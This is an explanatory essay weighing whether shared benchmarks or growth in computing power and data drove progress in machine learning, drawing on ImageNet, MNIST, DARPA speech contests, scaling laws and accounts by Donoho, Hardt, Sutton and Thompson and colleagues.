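# Benchmarks, Compute and Data as Causes of Progress in AI

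## Two explanations of progress in machine learning

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn a skill from examples, without a programmer writing out the rules. Researchers test these programs on shared benchmarks, which are public tasks with a dataset, a fixed test set and a metric, on which many groups compare their systems. Scores have improved enormously since the late 1980s, when shared benchmarks became common. Over the same period, computers became far more powerful and datasets far larger. One explanation is that benchmarks and the competition around them drove the progress. The other is that computing power and data drove it, and benchmarks did little more than measure it.

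The fall in error rates in the ImageNet challenge can be credited either to the contest or to the growth in computing power over the same period. In the challenge, which ran every year from 2010 to 2017, a program had five guesses at which of 1,000 labels had been given to each photograph. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error rate as 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, against about 5% for a trained person. The computation used to train notable AI models grew 4.4-fold a year from 2010 on, according to *Data on AI Models*, a database from the research organisation Epoch AI. At that rate, it would grow about 30,000-fold in seven years.

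*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the contest's organisers kept the training set at about 1.2 million images. Among entries that used only those images, the winning error still fell from 28.2% to 6.7% between 2010 and 2014, so a growing supply of labelled photographs cannot explain that fall. But the organisers did not hold computing power constant. In 2012 a neural network, a program built from layers of simple adjustable units, beat the runner-up by about ten percentage points. The organisers write that such networks became practical through a combination of plentiful training data, an efficient implementation and graphics processors.

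### The parts of a benchmark

A smaller example shows how the parts fit. MNIST, a benchmark from 1998, consists of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and the task is to tell which digit each image shows. The training set has 60,000 images with the right answers attached, and a program adjusts itself to these. The test set has 10,000 other images, which the program should not learn from. The metric turns the program's answers on the test set into a number. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write it in the general form

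$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $f$ is the program, $x_i$ is a test image, $y_i$ is the correct answer, $n$ is the number of test images and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. For MNIST the penalty is 1 for a misread digit and 0 otherwise, so the formula gives the share of digits that the program misreads.

The last part is the leaderboard, a public ranking of the scores. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, reprint the MNIST leaderboard as it stood in February 1999. A simple linear classifier had an error of 12.0%, or 1,200 misread digits. Comparing each image with the most similar training images gave an error of 5.0%, which fell to 2.4% when slanted digits were straightened first. The best entry, a combination of neural networks also trained on distorted copies of the digits, had an error of 0.7%. The leaderboard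 listed each method and its error but not the amount of computation used, so readers could see which method did best but not how much of the improvement came from faster machines.

### Four things a benchmark can do

"Benchmarks caused progress" can mean several things. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021) distinguishes six roles that benchmark datasets play. Four are enough for the question of causes. A benchmark can supply training data, measure performance, help researchers choose among methods, and attract people and money.

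Supplying data is the most tangible of these. The ImageNet challenge gave every group over a million labelled photographs that few could have collected alone. Practitioners also used the images for pre-training, which means training a model on a large general dataset before adapting it to another task, such as telling species apart.

Measurement lets researchers see how well their programs perform, and it produced the error curves that any explanation of progress has to account for, but it does not by itself change the programs.

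Benchmarks can contribute to progress by showing which existing ideas deserve further work. In 2006 Netflix released about 100 million film ratings and offered a million dollars for better predictions of what its subscribers would like. People commonly credit the contest with the success of matrix factorization, a technique that describes each viewer and each film by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. Barocas and colleagues point out that other researchers had proposed the technique for film recommendation as early as 1998. But nobody knew that it beat the usual approach of looking for similar viewers or similar films until the contest showed this publicly.

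A good small benchmark can also reduce the computing power this sorting takes. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt describes how researchers tested designs on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and moved only the promising ones to ImageNet.

Finally, contests attract many participants. The Netflix Prize drew 5,169 teams and 44,014 submissions in just under three years, and the ImageNet challenge drew more than fifty institutions in its first five years. It is much harder to say how many of these people would have worked on the same problems anyway.

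An explanation in terms of compute and data already includes some of the effects of benchmarks. It fully accounts for the training data they supply, since an image from a benchmark counts as data like any other. It also assumes measurement, because scores are what it explains. Selection is left out unless a study adds a term for better methods, and that term does not show the benefit of selection separately. The money that a benchmark attracts is counted as extra compute, with no explanation of why anyone decided to spend it.

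### Compute, data and scaling laws

In this literature, compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are additions and multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. FLOP measures the total number of operations, not speed, so a slow machine running for a month can deliver as much compute as a fast one running for a day. Dataset size is the number of distinct examples. Our World in Data (2026) gives the example of a pupil who learns to identify birds from 100 photographs. The dataset size is 100 however many times the pupil reviews them. For language models, the unit is the token, which is a word or a piece of one.

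Both compute and training data have grown enormously. In Epoch AI's table of language models, a 2010 model from Johns Hopkins University used $5.4 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP and 6.4 million data points. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, previewed in 2025, used $5.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and 30 trillion data points, roughly a billion times the compute and nearly five million times the data. According to the November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, compute for the leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020.

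A scaling law connects these inputs to performance. It is a fitted curve that relates a model's error to its size, training data and compute. The most popular form comes from experiments at the company DeepMind, whose researchers trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. $N$ is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss remaining with an infinitely large model and infinite data. $A$ and $B$ scale the losses due to limited model size and limited data, respectively, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly those losses shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. Compute affects the loss through both $N$ and $D$, because training takes roughly six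 operations per parameter per token.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted this curve to 240 data points recovered from a published graph, and found $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $B = 2085.43$, $\alpha = 0.3478$ and $\beta = 0.3658$. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.97, of which about 0.16 comes from the two terms that scale can reduce. Each tenfold increase in compute, split evenly between a bigger model and more text, removes about a third of what remains of that 0.16. The returns diminish predictably, which is a large part of why so many people find the compute explanation convincing.

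The formula's five constants apply to one training recipe (the model's architecture, optimizer and settings) and one kind of data. A better recipe changes the constants, and the curve cannot show where that recipe came from. The constants are also uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues tried to replicate the original estimates and found that they fitted the data poorly, partly because the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, examined four published sets of training runs and looked for other curves that fitted at least as well as the one from the standard procedure. When they extended these curves to much larger models, the compute implied for the same loss differed by factors of 14 to 146, depending on the set. A scaling law is therefore good evidence that more compute helps, but much weaker evidence of how much a given increase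 helped.

### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Methods improve too. Algorithmic progress is the improvement that growth in compute, or in some studies compute and data, doesn't explain. Researchers usually express it as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an improvement cuts the compute needed to reach a given performance. If a new design matches the old one's score with a tenth of the compute, its compute-equivalent gain is 10. Effective compute is the actual training compute multiplied by that gain, so a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP with the new design is equivalent to $10^{25}$ FLOP with the old one.

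An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter collects estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Its best guess is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold, and the error bars on the published estimates run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. The name "algorithmic progress" is somewhat misleading. The essay argues that much of the gain probably comes from better data, such as carefully filtered web text, which the usual calculation counts as algorithmic. Some improvements are also scale-dependent, meaning that their gain grows with the amount of compute, so it is unclear whether to credit the idea or the larger computer.

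Researchers making these calculations often use benchmark scores to decide whether two models perform equally well, but they never count benchmarks among the causes of progress.

### Strong and weak claims

The strong form of the benchmark explanation is that competition on shared tests was the main cause of progress, and that without it the field would have advanced far less, no matter what computers it had. Hardt's essay comes close to this when it states that "competitive leaderboard climbing has been the main way machine learning advances." *Introduction to Computer Vision* similarly states that a shared competition drives progress and that a big labelled dataset alone does not. The statistician David Donoho has made a similar argument that also includes open data and shared code. The weak form is only that benchmarks helped researchers find and agree on good methods sooner.

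The strong form of the compute explanation is that progress follows from scale, and that researchers with enough compute and data would have found workable methods with or without leaderboards. Epoch AI sums up its trend data by saying that "the story is dominated by scale", and the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in a 2019 essay that general methods that exploit computing power work best in the long run. The weak form is that compute and data set the limits of what was possible at any time, while people's choices determined how close the field came to those limits.

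The weak forms of the two explanations are compatible, and both are probably true. The dispute is over the strong forms, each of which has an obvious difficulty.

Benchmarks existed long before progress became fast, which makes it harder to credit them for it. Hardt and Recht trace the first benchmark to 1959, when Bill Highleyman and a colleague at Bell Labs scanned 1,800 handwritten letters and digits onto punch cards. Highleyman later mailed copies to other groups. One early attempt misread about 60% of the test characters, a second misread 41.7%, and a team at Stanford Research Institute got down to 31.7%. That team concluded that it needed larger and better datasets, and decades passed before MNIST provided one. A shared benchmark therefore led to only limited progress without more data. But perhaps fewer than twenty copies ever circulated, too few for a field-wide competition, so a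 defender of benchmarks could fairly call this a poor test of the idea.

The algorithmic progress just described is a difficulty for the compute explanation. If the compute needed for a given result really falls several-fold a year, then something besides scale is causing much of the progress. A defender of compute can reply that the most important improvements let researchers use bigger computers, and that finding them took many expensive experiments. That may be right, but it doesn't show that benchmarks were unimportant, since researchers still had to compare the results of those experiments.

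### Inputs and institutions

Part of the disagreement comes from assuming that crediting either compute or benchmarks means giving less credit to the other. Compute, data and methods are direct inputs to a training run, and changing any of them changes the resulting model. Benchmarks are mostly institutions, like funding agencies, conferences and companies. They affect which inputs people produce and how they use them. The exception is a benchmark's training set, which is itself a direct input.

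In a second ImageNet task, finding and outlining every object in a picture, the winning score rose from 22.6% in 2013 to 43.9% in 2014. The score rewards correct detections and penalises false ones. The training set had also grown, so the organisers, Russakovsky and colleagues, tried to separate the effect of more data from that of better methods. One team's 2013 system improved from 22.6% to 26.3% when it was trained on the larger 2014 set. The team's improved 2014 method scored 32.0% when trained on the same set. For this team, the extra data added about 4 points and the new method about 6, although the comparison did not hold compute fixed.

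Neither number measures the benchmark's effect, because the division into data and method would be the same whether the benchmark caused nearly all of those 10 points or almost none. The challenge supplied the larger dataset and gave the team a reason to improve its method by a deadline, but the team might have gathered similar data and had the same ideas anyway.

Benchmarks may also have contributed to the increase in compute. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to higher spending, and less of it to better hardware. Companies spend more when they expect results, and benchmark scores could have helped persuade them. So even if compute accounted for 80% of some improvement, benchmarks could have contributed to more than the other 20%.

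Evidence on how much benchmarks contributed to progress comes from the testimony of people who took part, long-run records of computing power, and statistical studies that divide published gains among compute, data and methods. It also comes from experiments that retrain models with one input changed, contests that fix the hardware, retests of leaderboard gains under the same conditions, and comparisons across fields.

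## Historical testimony that shared benchmarks drove the field

The claim that benchmarks drove machine learning comes mostly from participants and from historians who interviewed them. Many of them trace the modern practice to speech recognition contests run in the 1980s by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military.

### DARPA's speech contests

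In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, likened the appeal of speech recognition to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and apart from one programme in the early 1970s, American funders gave the field little money until 1986. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes how DARPA returned to the subject. In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager with a small budget, proposed that teams compete to transcribe recordings they had not worked with before. The team with the most words right would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. His proposal became the common task framework, which consists of public training data, enrolled competitors and a neutral scorer with a withheld test set.

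Charles Wayne, who had come to DARPA from the National Security Agency, organised the first contest in 1987 with two entrants. A team at Carnegie Mellon University entered a system built on explicit rules. The company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that learns from recordings which sounds and words are likely to follow one another. The statistical model won narrowly, which surprised everyone involved. Five more teams joined the following year, and the statistical approach won decisively.

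The language researcher Kenneth Church, whom Barocas and colleagues quote, gives two reasons why this revived the field. First, funders could see progress, because the contests produced plots that programme managers could show them. Second, researchers could improve their systems in small steps. Church says that people who had objected to two tests a year began to test themselves every hour. Koch and Peterson add that clear tasks and scores helped newcomers to enter the field. An outsider with a better score deserved attention, whichever side they took in the field's theoretical disputes.

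This is a believable account of how a contest can speed up research, but the winning idea, hidden Markov models, dated from the 1960s. John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's system, told Koch and Peterson that linguists used to dismiss the models as "dumb engineering", largely because computers were too slow and digital recordings too scarce to train them properly. By 1987 both obstacles were shrinking. The contest showed that an old idea had become practical, much as the Netflix Prize later did for matrix factorization.

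It is also unclear whether the field needed DARPA to start measuring performance, since some researchers wanted more testing before the contests had shown their worth. The AI pioneer John McCarthy called for more rigorous evaluation in a 1984 address, and Pat Langley, editor of the journal *Machine Learning*, made a similar appeal in 1988. Drummond's *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science (Revisited)* describes Langley's appeal as influential, but complains that researchers went on to ignore most of his advice while filling their papers with tables of results. Drummond and Japkowicz's *Warning* goes further and calls the habit a harmful addiction that is very difficult to give up.

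### Koch and Peterson's three periods

Koch and Peterson place the DARPA episode in a history of AI research from 1956 to 2021. They interviewed 45 people, including the officials at DARPA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) who introduced the contests, engineers who built early statistical systems, managers at technology companies, and critics of deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers). They also read archives and old editorials. They searched 90,000 papers published in 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018 for five approaches to AI, and estimated when each approach's publication rate changed.

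In the first period, up to 1987, most leading researchers tried to build intelligence out of symbols and logical rules. DARPA gave a few elite groups millions of dollars a year with few conditions. Its programme managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work, and an official history describes them watching speakers at project meetings for signs of nervousness. Rival schools disagreed about what intelligence was and had no shared test to settle the matter. Researchers demonstrated their programs on toy problems, such as stacking virtual blocks, and the methods rarely worked on larger ones. Funding collapsed in the late 1980s after expert systems, programs that reasoned from hand-coded knowledge, failed commercially.

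Koch and Peterson call the second period, from 1987 to 2011, the benchmarking era. Contests spread from speech and language to information retrieval and computer vision. Researchers no longer had to agree on a theory of intelligence, because they could compare methods by predictive accuracy. A small gain on a leaderboard meant steady progress, and a large jump pointed to an important new method. Several families of methods flourished side by side, including decision trees, support vector machines and neural networks. None pulled far ahead, which Koch and Peterson attribute to the limited data and computing power available for all of them.

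Neural networks then became the dominant approach. Papers on deep learning multiplied from 2013 on, while publication rates for other approaches stayed roughly flat. The turning point was AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. According to Koch and Peterson, its design was nearly identical to that of LeNet, a network from 1989. AlexNet had 60 million parameters, compared with about 10,000 for LeNet, and its designers could train it because they had graphics processors and ImageNet's photographs.

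Koch and Peterson conclude that benchmarking prepared the field for deep learning by making accuracy on set tasks the measure of success. They argue that deep learning then beat other approaches because it benefited most from large datasets and better hardware, not because of any major intellectual advance. Their account fits the weak forms of the benchmark and compute explanations better than the strong form of either.

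The first half of that conclusion is harder to establish than the second. Researchers before 1987 lacked both shared tests and adequate computers, and Koch and Peterson name both among the reasons those researchers failed. Both conditions improved in the following years, so comparing the two periods cannot separate their effects. The publication counts do not help, because they start in 1993, six years after the first speech contest. They document the later shift to deep learning, and they measure how popular a method was, not how well it worked. The study's evidence for the effect of the contests themselves comes from recollections and documents, and some of the interviewees had set up the contests.

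Some of the same interviewees also give a good deal of credit to money and scale. Elham Tabassi of NIST told Koch and Peterson that technology advances "when the money start pouring in", which she said requires a clear application and a well-formulated challenge. An anonymous scientist at Apple described adding more data and computation as the path of least resistance because, unlike searching for new ideas, it guarantees some improvement.

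These two accounts are compatible if benchmark results helped to attract the money. The timing partly fits. Facebook opened its AI laboratory in 2013, the year after AlexNet's victory, and Google bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014. But Google had founded its deep learning group, Google Brain, in 2011, so at least some of the investment began before AlexNet won.

Koch and Peterson see drawbacks as well as benefits in benchmarks. Papers in the 1990s often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which rewarded methods that learned from little data. Tables that listed only accuracy largely replaced those plots. Once researchers needed top scores to publish, their safest course was to adjust the current best system slightly. If that pushed aside methods that would have done better in the long run, benchmarks could have sped up progress on deep learning while slowing progress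 overall, but nobody knows how good the neglected methods would have become.

The later version of this study, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes the relationship between benchmarking and deep learning as a "symbiosis". Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, and large neural networks excelled at it. Those networks were also so hard to interpret that reviewers struggled to judge them by anything except their scores, which made benchmarks even more important. On this account the causation runs both ways, and benchmarks and rapid progress appear together partly because the success of deep learning spread benchmarking.

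### Donoho and frictionless reproducibility

The statistician David Donoho described the common task framework in *50 years of Data Science* as the "secret sauce" of researchers who work on prediction. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, Donoho (2023) argues that contests alone are not enough, and that a field progresses fastest when it combines open data, code that others can rerun, and public challenges with a leaderboard. He calls this combination frictionless reproducibility and holds it responsible for the recent progress in AI.

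When data, code and a challenge are shared, a researcher who hears of a new result can download the data and code and reproduce it within minutes. They change something, rerun the program and publish the new score and code, and others then start from the improved version. Donoho explains that without shared code, as in the Netflix Prize, competitors can see that a rival's method works but cannot build on it directly; without shared data, they cannot check or extend one another's results; and without a challenge, there is no single number that many people want to improve.

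Donoho draws largely on what he has seen in almost 50 years of data analysis, along with examples from several fields. One is Seurat, a software package for analysing gene activity in single cells. Over a few meetings, a colleague went from asking whether Seurat could be trusted to insisting that nobody would take their results seriously without it. Donoho studied the competing packages and concluded that Seurat had spread because it was the easiest to adopt, almost regardless of its other qualities. The example supports his claim that methods spread quickly when they are easy to share. It also shows that a method can spread quickly without being the best, so fast adoption alone is not evidence of progress.

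His examples also suggest that the full combination isn't always necessary. Donoho credits challenges with raising the recognition of faces, fingerprints and irises to human level before deep learning arrived. But he also says that competitors in DARPA's biometric challenges could not build on one another's code, and that some DARPA contests let entrants keep their methods secret. Either contests without shared code were enough for large gains, or something else, such as faster computers, also contributed.

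Computing power also helped make sharing possible. Donoho estimates that the world's computing capacity is perhaps 10,000 times what it was when the smartphone era began, and says the cloud services built in those years made instant access to data and code possible. If so, growth in computing power helped cause both frictionless reproducibility and larger models, and the two would have risen together even if only one of them improved AI.

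### Brutal scaling

Donoho calls the rival explanation "brutal scaling", the practice of throwing more and better computing resources at a problem. He accepts that it worked in the decade before 2023, but considers it a speculative bet that succeeded by luck. He thinks large companies promote the idea that scale is the only path because it implies that they own the future of AI. He also objects that, on the published curves, enormous increases in model size and data bring small improvements in performance. He expected that training costs could not grow another hundredfold or thousandfold in the next decade.

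The poor return on added compute is a reason to worry about future costs, but if a past improvement needed a thousand times more compute and companies bought it, that compute still contributed to the improvement. A better argument against crediting compute is that it depends on ideas. Donoho points to the fast Fourier transform, an algorithm from the 1960s that made much of modern communications practical. He argues that without products based on such ideas, customers would not have paid for decades of faster chips. That is plausible, but it is an argument for good algorithms in general rather than for benchmarks in particular.

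His forecast that scaling would fade has not held up so far. Epoch AI reports that the compute used for leading language models grows fivefold a year, which implies growth of about 125-fold in the three years after he wrote. Companies clearly kept scaling, although their costs rose less than their compute because each operation became cheaper.

The secrecy of these companies is a bigger problem for his thesis. Koch and Peterson report that OpenAI, then the leader in language models, stopped releasing full papers and code as it commercialised its models after 2020. If progress depended on all three ingredients, withholding two of them should have slowed the leaders. Donoho considered this a temporary detour and expected the open research community to narrow the gap, but Koch and Peterson expected open models to lag for as long as scale matters. In Donoho's defence, the closed laboratories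 built on methods that others had published, including the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. Openness may have been essential for finding such methods but much less important for scaling them up.

### The counterfactual without AlexNet

Unlike most of these witnesses, Donoho says what he thinks could have happened if deep learning had not risen to prominence in 2012, or transformers in 2017. He maintains that data science could still have produced many striking improvements, with other methods in "the starring roles".

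He explains in a footnote that companies and universities put thousands of highly paid researchers and billions of dollars of computing into deep learning, and argues that other methods would have improved similarly with equivalent resources and rewards. He adds that challenges had produced large gains with older techniques, and that later research found a more explainable and far cheaper design that could have matched AlexNet's gain in 2012. If someone had entered that design in the contest, it might have attracted the investment and become the ancestor of today's systems.

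But this thought experiment changes only the method and keeps both the contests and the billions of dollars. A defender of compute could accept it, since the strong compute explanation also holds that researchers with enough resources would have found some method that worked. To support benchmarks over compute, Donoho would have to keep the money and remove the contests. He does say that without nearly frictionless reproducibility the progress could not have come within a decade, because fewer people would have contributed and researchers would have been less sure which results to trust. He is an experienced observer, but he offers no comparison that would test this judgement.

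The assumption of equal investment is also doubtful. Koch and Peterson write that other families of methods could not exploit graphics processors or larger datasets to the same extent as neural networks. If that is right, the same money would have produced less progress with those methods. But nobody spent billions adapting them to new hardware, so their weakness might partly reflect neglect. A single contest entry that matched AlexNet would not settle this either, because progress over the next decade depended on how much a method improved with each increase in scale.

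The *Harvard Data Science Review* published Donoho's article with sixteen replies and his response. Peter Rousseeuw raised the counterfactual in the title of his reply, "An Alternate History for Machine Learning?" Matan Gavish, who was already preparing another essay with Donoho, titled his reply "A Familiar, Invisible Engine Is Driving the AI Revolution". Benjamin Recht wrote about how the practice produces its effects in "The Mechanics of Frictionless Reproducibility".

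The statistician Andrew Gelman, another respondent, agrees with the basic idea in *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024). He finds it natural that researchers move faster when they can repeat an analysis at the press of a button, and contrasts this with the unreplicable findings that damaged social psychology.

Gelman's post also includes comments by the computer scientist Jessica Hullman, who agrees that frictionless reproducibility is a critical driver of progress but adds another: machine learning researchers can often train a program to optimise the metric used to evaluate it. A field whose goals are harder to express as a formula might adopt open data, code and challenges and still advance slowly. Even within machine learning, shared tests evidently do not guarantee rapid progress. Hullman mentions a graph showing that certified robustness, a guarantee that small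 changes to an input will not alter a model's answer, had barely improved on several common benchmarks in seven or eight years.

A reader of the post made the more practical objection that companies often gain more by keeping code secret than by sharing it, and that privacy rules restrict medical and educational data. This counts against Donoho's hope that other fields will follow machine learning. It also suggests that machine learning may have been unusually favourable because researchers had plenty of images and text they could share.

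### Success without an established reason

Moritz Hardt, of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, is just as convinced that benchmarks drove progress, but he does not think anyone knew why they should. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians advised researchers to lock test sets away, because a researcher who checks the same test set repeatedly can end up with a program that suits its peculiarities and does worse on new data. Machine learning researchers instead put their test sets on the internet. They published more than 15,000 papers with results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures.

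His explanation is that rankings proved much more reliable than scores. A model's accuracy often changes a lot from one dataset to another, even when the two are similar, but the better of two models on ImageNet usually remains the better one elsewhere. This is enough for benchmarks to help researchers choose among methods. According to *Train test split* (2025), Recht, one of those who measured this reliability, said he was "frankly flabbergasted" when the models that did best on an old test set also did best on a new one.

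Recht (2025), in *Metascience of pull requests*, agrees with Donoho that machine learning has thrived on shared data, re-executable code and competitive testing. He explains the success by analogy with distributed optimization, in which many computers work on parts of one problem and pool their results. In this analogy, each research group is one of the computers, trying its own changes and passing on what works. Recht regrets that people around the field would rather devise more statistical tests than study why the practice works so well. He and Donoho, two of the practice's best-known defenders, agree that the explanation is unfinished.

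Hardt's argument also has a gap. He writes that anyone who accepts that progress in AI is real must also accept that benchmarks have, in some sense, worked. They did work as a way of ranking models, but the progress could have been real and the rankings accurate even if faster computers had produced nearly all the gains. Hardt himself describes the success of benchmarks as an observation made in hindsight, not a scientific lesson.

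Hardt also argues that the conditions for this success changed when developers began to train models on text from across the internet. Outsiders no longer know what data a model was trained on, so a weaker model may rank higher because its training data happened to resemble the test. He compares such a model to a worse student who prepared better for the exam. One remedy is to give every model the same additional training on the task before comparing them.

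Rankings also became less stable, because language models can attempt almost any task and benchmark designers combine many tasks into one ranking. Adding a few weak models to such a benchmark can change the order of the best ones. As models overtake the people who grade them, designers are turning to other models as judges, which tend to favour their own answers. Statistical corrections help little when the judge is no better than the model it grades, at best as much as doubling the number of human-checked answers would.

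These changes provide a rough test of the strong benchmark explanation. If reliable public rankings were the main cause of progress, progress should have slowed as the rankings became less reliable. Instead, language models have kept improving quickly, while their developers spent far more on compute. This somewhat favours the compute explanation, but it isn't decisive, because companies also run private tests that may guide their researchers just as well as the old leaderboards did.

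### How much difference the contests made

Testimony is most useful for establishing the order of events and how people made their decisions. In the DARPA case the order is reasonably clear: Sears proposed the contests, a statistical system won them, and researchers who had dismissed such systems changed their minds. The participants can also explain why they changed their minds, which cannot be learned from a curve of falling error rates.

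The people who were there cannot say how long the same change would have taken without the contests, because they saw only the history in which the contests took place. Faster computers and more plentiful digital recordings were by themselves weakening the main objection to hidden Markov models. The contests may have brought the models' acceptance forward by two years or by fifteen. Many of those who tell this history had also organised contests, won them or spent years recommending them to others.

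## The long-run case for computing power

Faster computers can also be seen as the main cause of progress in speech recognition. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) explains progress in speech, chess, Go and computer vision this way. He concludes that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have beaten the alternatives by a large margin. His essay is short and contains no data, but it is the usual starting point for the compute explanation.

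### The bitter lesson

The argument starts from the cost of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Yet most researchers work as if their computing power were fixed. If it were, one of the few ways to improve a program would be to build in what people know about the task, such as chess strategy or the workings of the human vocal tract. This helps at first, and researchers find it satisfying. But within a few years far more computing power becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake the hand-built ones. Built-in knowledge also tends to complicate a program, which makes it harder to speed up with more computation.

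Sutton finds this pattern in four fields. The chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves, while most computer chess researchers had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Computer Go followed the same course 20 years later, except that the winning programs also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, hidden Markov models, which did much more computation, beat systems built on knowledge of words and sounds. In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and other hand-chosen features.

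He concludes that researchers should build in only general methods for discovering things and leave the discoveries to the machine. He thinks search and learning are the two methods that can use unlimited computation.

These four examples are well-known successes, chosen after the outcome was clear. Sutton leaves out the general methods that researchers scaled up without success and the cases in which built-in knowledge lasted. "In the long run" has no deadline, so a hand-built system that still leads its field can never count as a counterexample. The essay makes a good case that computation made the winning methods possible, but a weaker case that nothing else mattered much.

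### How researchers recognised the winners

Sutton makes no direct claim about benchmarks, but researchers in all four fields had a public way to tell which method worked better. Chess and Go games have winners, DARPA held contests in speech recognition, and computer vision had ImageNet. Sutton recalls that the defeated chess researchers "were not good losers". They objected that brute-force search was not a general strategy and was not how people played, but they could not deny that it had won.

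So cheap computation may have made the winning methods possible while contests got people to accept them. The speech recognition case suggests that acceptance could still be slow. Sutton places the decisive competition in the 1970s and says that statistical methods then took decades to become dominant in language processing. Koch and Peterson describe a contest with the same outcome that took place in 1987. If Sutton's date is right, one contest was not enough to change the field.

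Benchmarks could delay the shift Sutton describes from hand-tuned programs to general methods, because leaderboards rank programs by their current scores. A hand-tuned program could stay ahead of a general method that would beat it given a hundred times the computing power.

### Performance and computing power in five fields

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, tested the long-run claim with data. They collected records of computing power and performance for chess programs, Go programs, temperature forecasts by the US weather agency NOAA, predictions of how proteins fold, and exploratory offshore drilling by the oil company BP. For each field they fitted the line

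$$P = a + b \log_{10} C$$

where $P$ is performance, $C$ is computing power, $a$ is a constant and $b$ is the gain that goes with a tenfold increase in computing power. $C$ usually measures the speed of the machine that plays the game or makes the forecast, so it differs from training compute. The fit also gives an $R^2$, the share of the variation in performance that the line accounts for. The last two columns of the table come from a second test, which compares changes from one observation to the next.

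| Field | Gain per tenfold increase | $R^2$ | Gain, from changes | $R^2$, from changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 0.88 | 93 Elo points | 0.03 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 0.49 | 209 Elo points | 0.24 |
| Temperature, 3 days ahead | 0.33 °F less error | 0.94 | 0.21 °F less error | 0.37 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 0.87 | 7.5 points out of 100 | 0.95 |
| Oil drilling (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 0.85 | 22 percentage points | 0.18 |

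Elo points measure playing strength, and a player with a 242-point lead should score about 80% against the weaker player. Each further gain of that size requires ten times as much computing power as the last. Computing power could still contribute a lot because its use grew quickly, by 38% a year in chess and 95% a year in Go. Thompson and colleagues conclude that it explains between 49% and 94% of the improvement in these fields.

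That conclusion may overstate the effect of computing power, because other things were improving too. In the weather data, computing power rose so steadily that the calendar year alone accounts for 98% of the variation in its logarithm. Anything else that improved steadily over the same decades, such as algorithms or satellite observations, would also correlate with better forecasts, and its effect would be attributed to computing power in the regression. In chess, the regression on computing power leaves only 12% of the variation for all other causes. Yet by one estimate, a modern program could have matched Kasparov on a single 1994 computer, which suggests that better software contributed more than that.

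The test on changes removes the shared trend by checking whether performance jumped when computing power jumped, and the relationship becomes much weaker. The result for Go holds up best, with the gain per tenfold increase in computing power falling only from 246 to 209 points. The chess comparisons are too scattered to be good evidence either way. For temperature forecasts four to seven days ahead, there is no statistically significant effect. The protein result looks strong but comes from only four changes. Thompson and colleagues fairly point out that the test is harsh, because it counts only immediate effects and programmers may need years to exploit a new machine.

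Their main defence of the causal claim is that engineers have tested it directly. NOAA's staff can let a forecast that must normally finish in one hour run for two, see whether it improves, and use the result to request a faster computer. Organisations have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these machines, presumably because they expected better results. This is convincing evidence that computing power helps, but it doesn't establish what share of the progress is due to it.

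An experiment in the study's supplement suggests that much of the historical gain came from factors other than computing power. The volunteer computing project Rosetta@home kept its protein-folding method the same and calculated more candidate structures for each protein. For the hardest proteins, ten times more computation added at most 3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 6.7 points in the historical data. Better methods could account for much of the difference, since two of the five historical data points are successive versions of DeepMind's program AlphaFold. Other programs might also gain more from extra computation than Rosetta@home's did.

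The regressions contain no term for benchmarks, even though some of the performance data came from contests. The protein scores are from CASP, a shared benchmark in which groups predict structures that laboratories have measured. The contest kept a careful record of progress but almost no record of computing power, one likely cause of that progress. Thompson and colleagues read about 200 papers on CASP entries and could work out the computing power used in only five cases. If CASP helped researchers choose better methods, that benefit could appear in the regression as an effect of computing power, because both grew over the same years.

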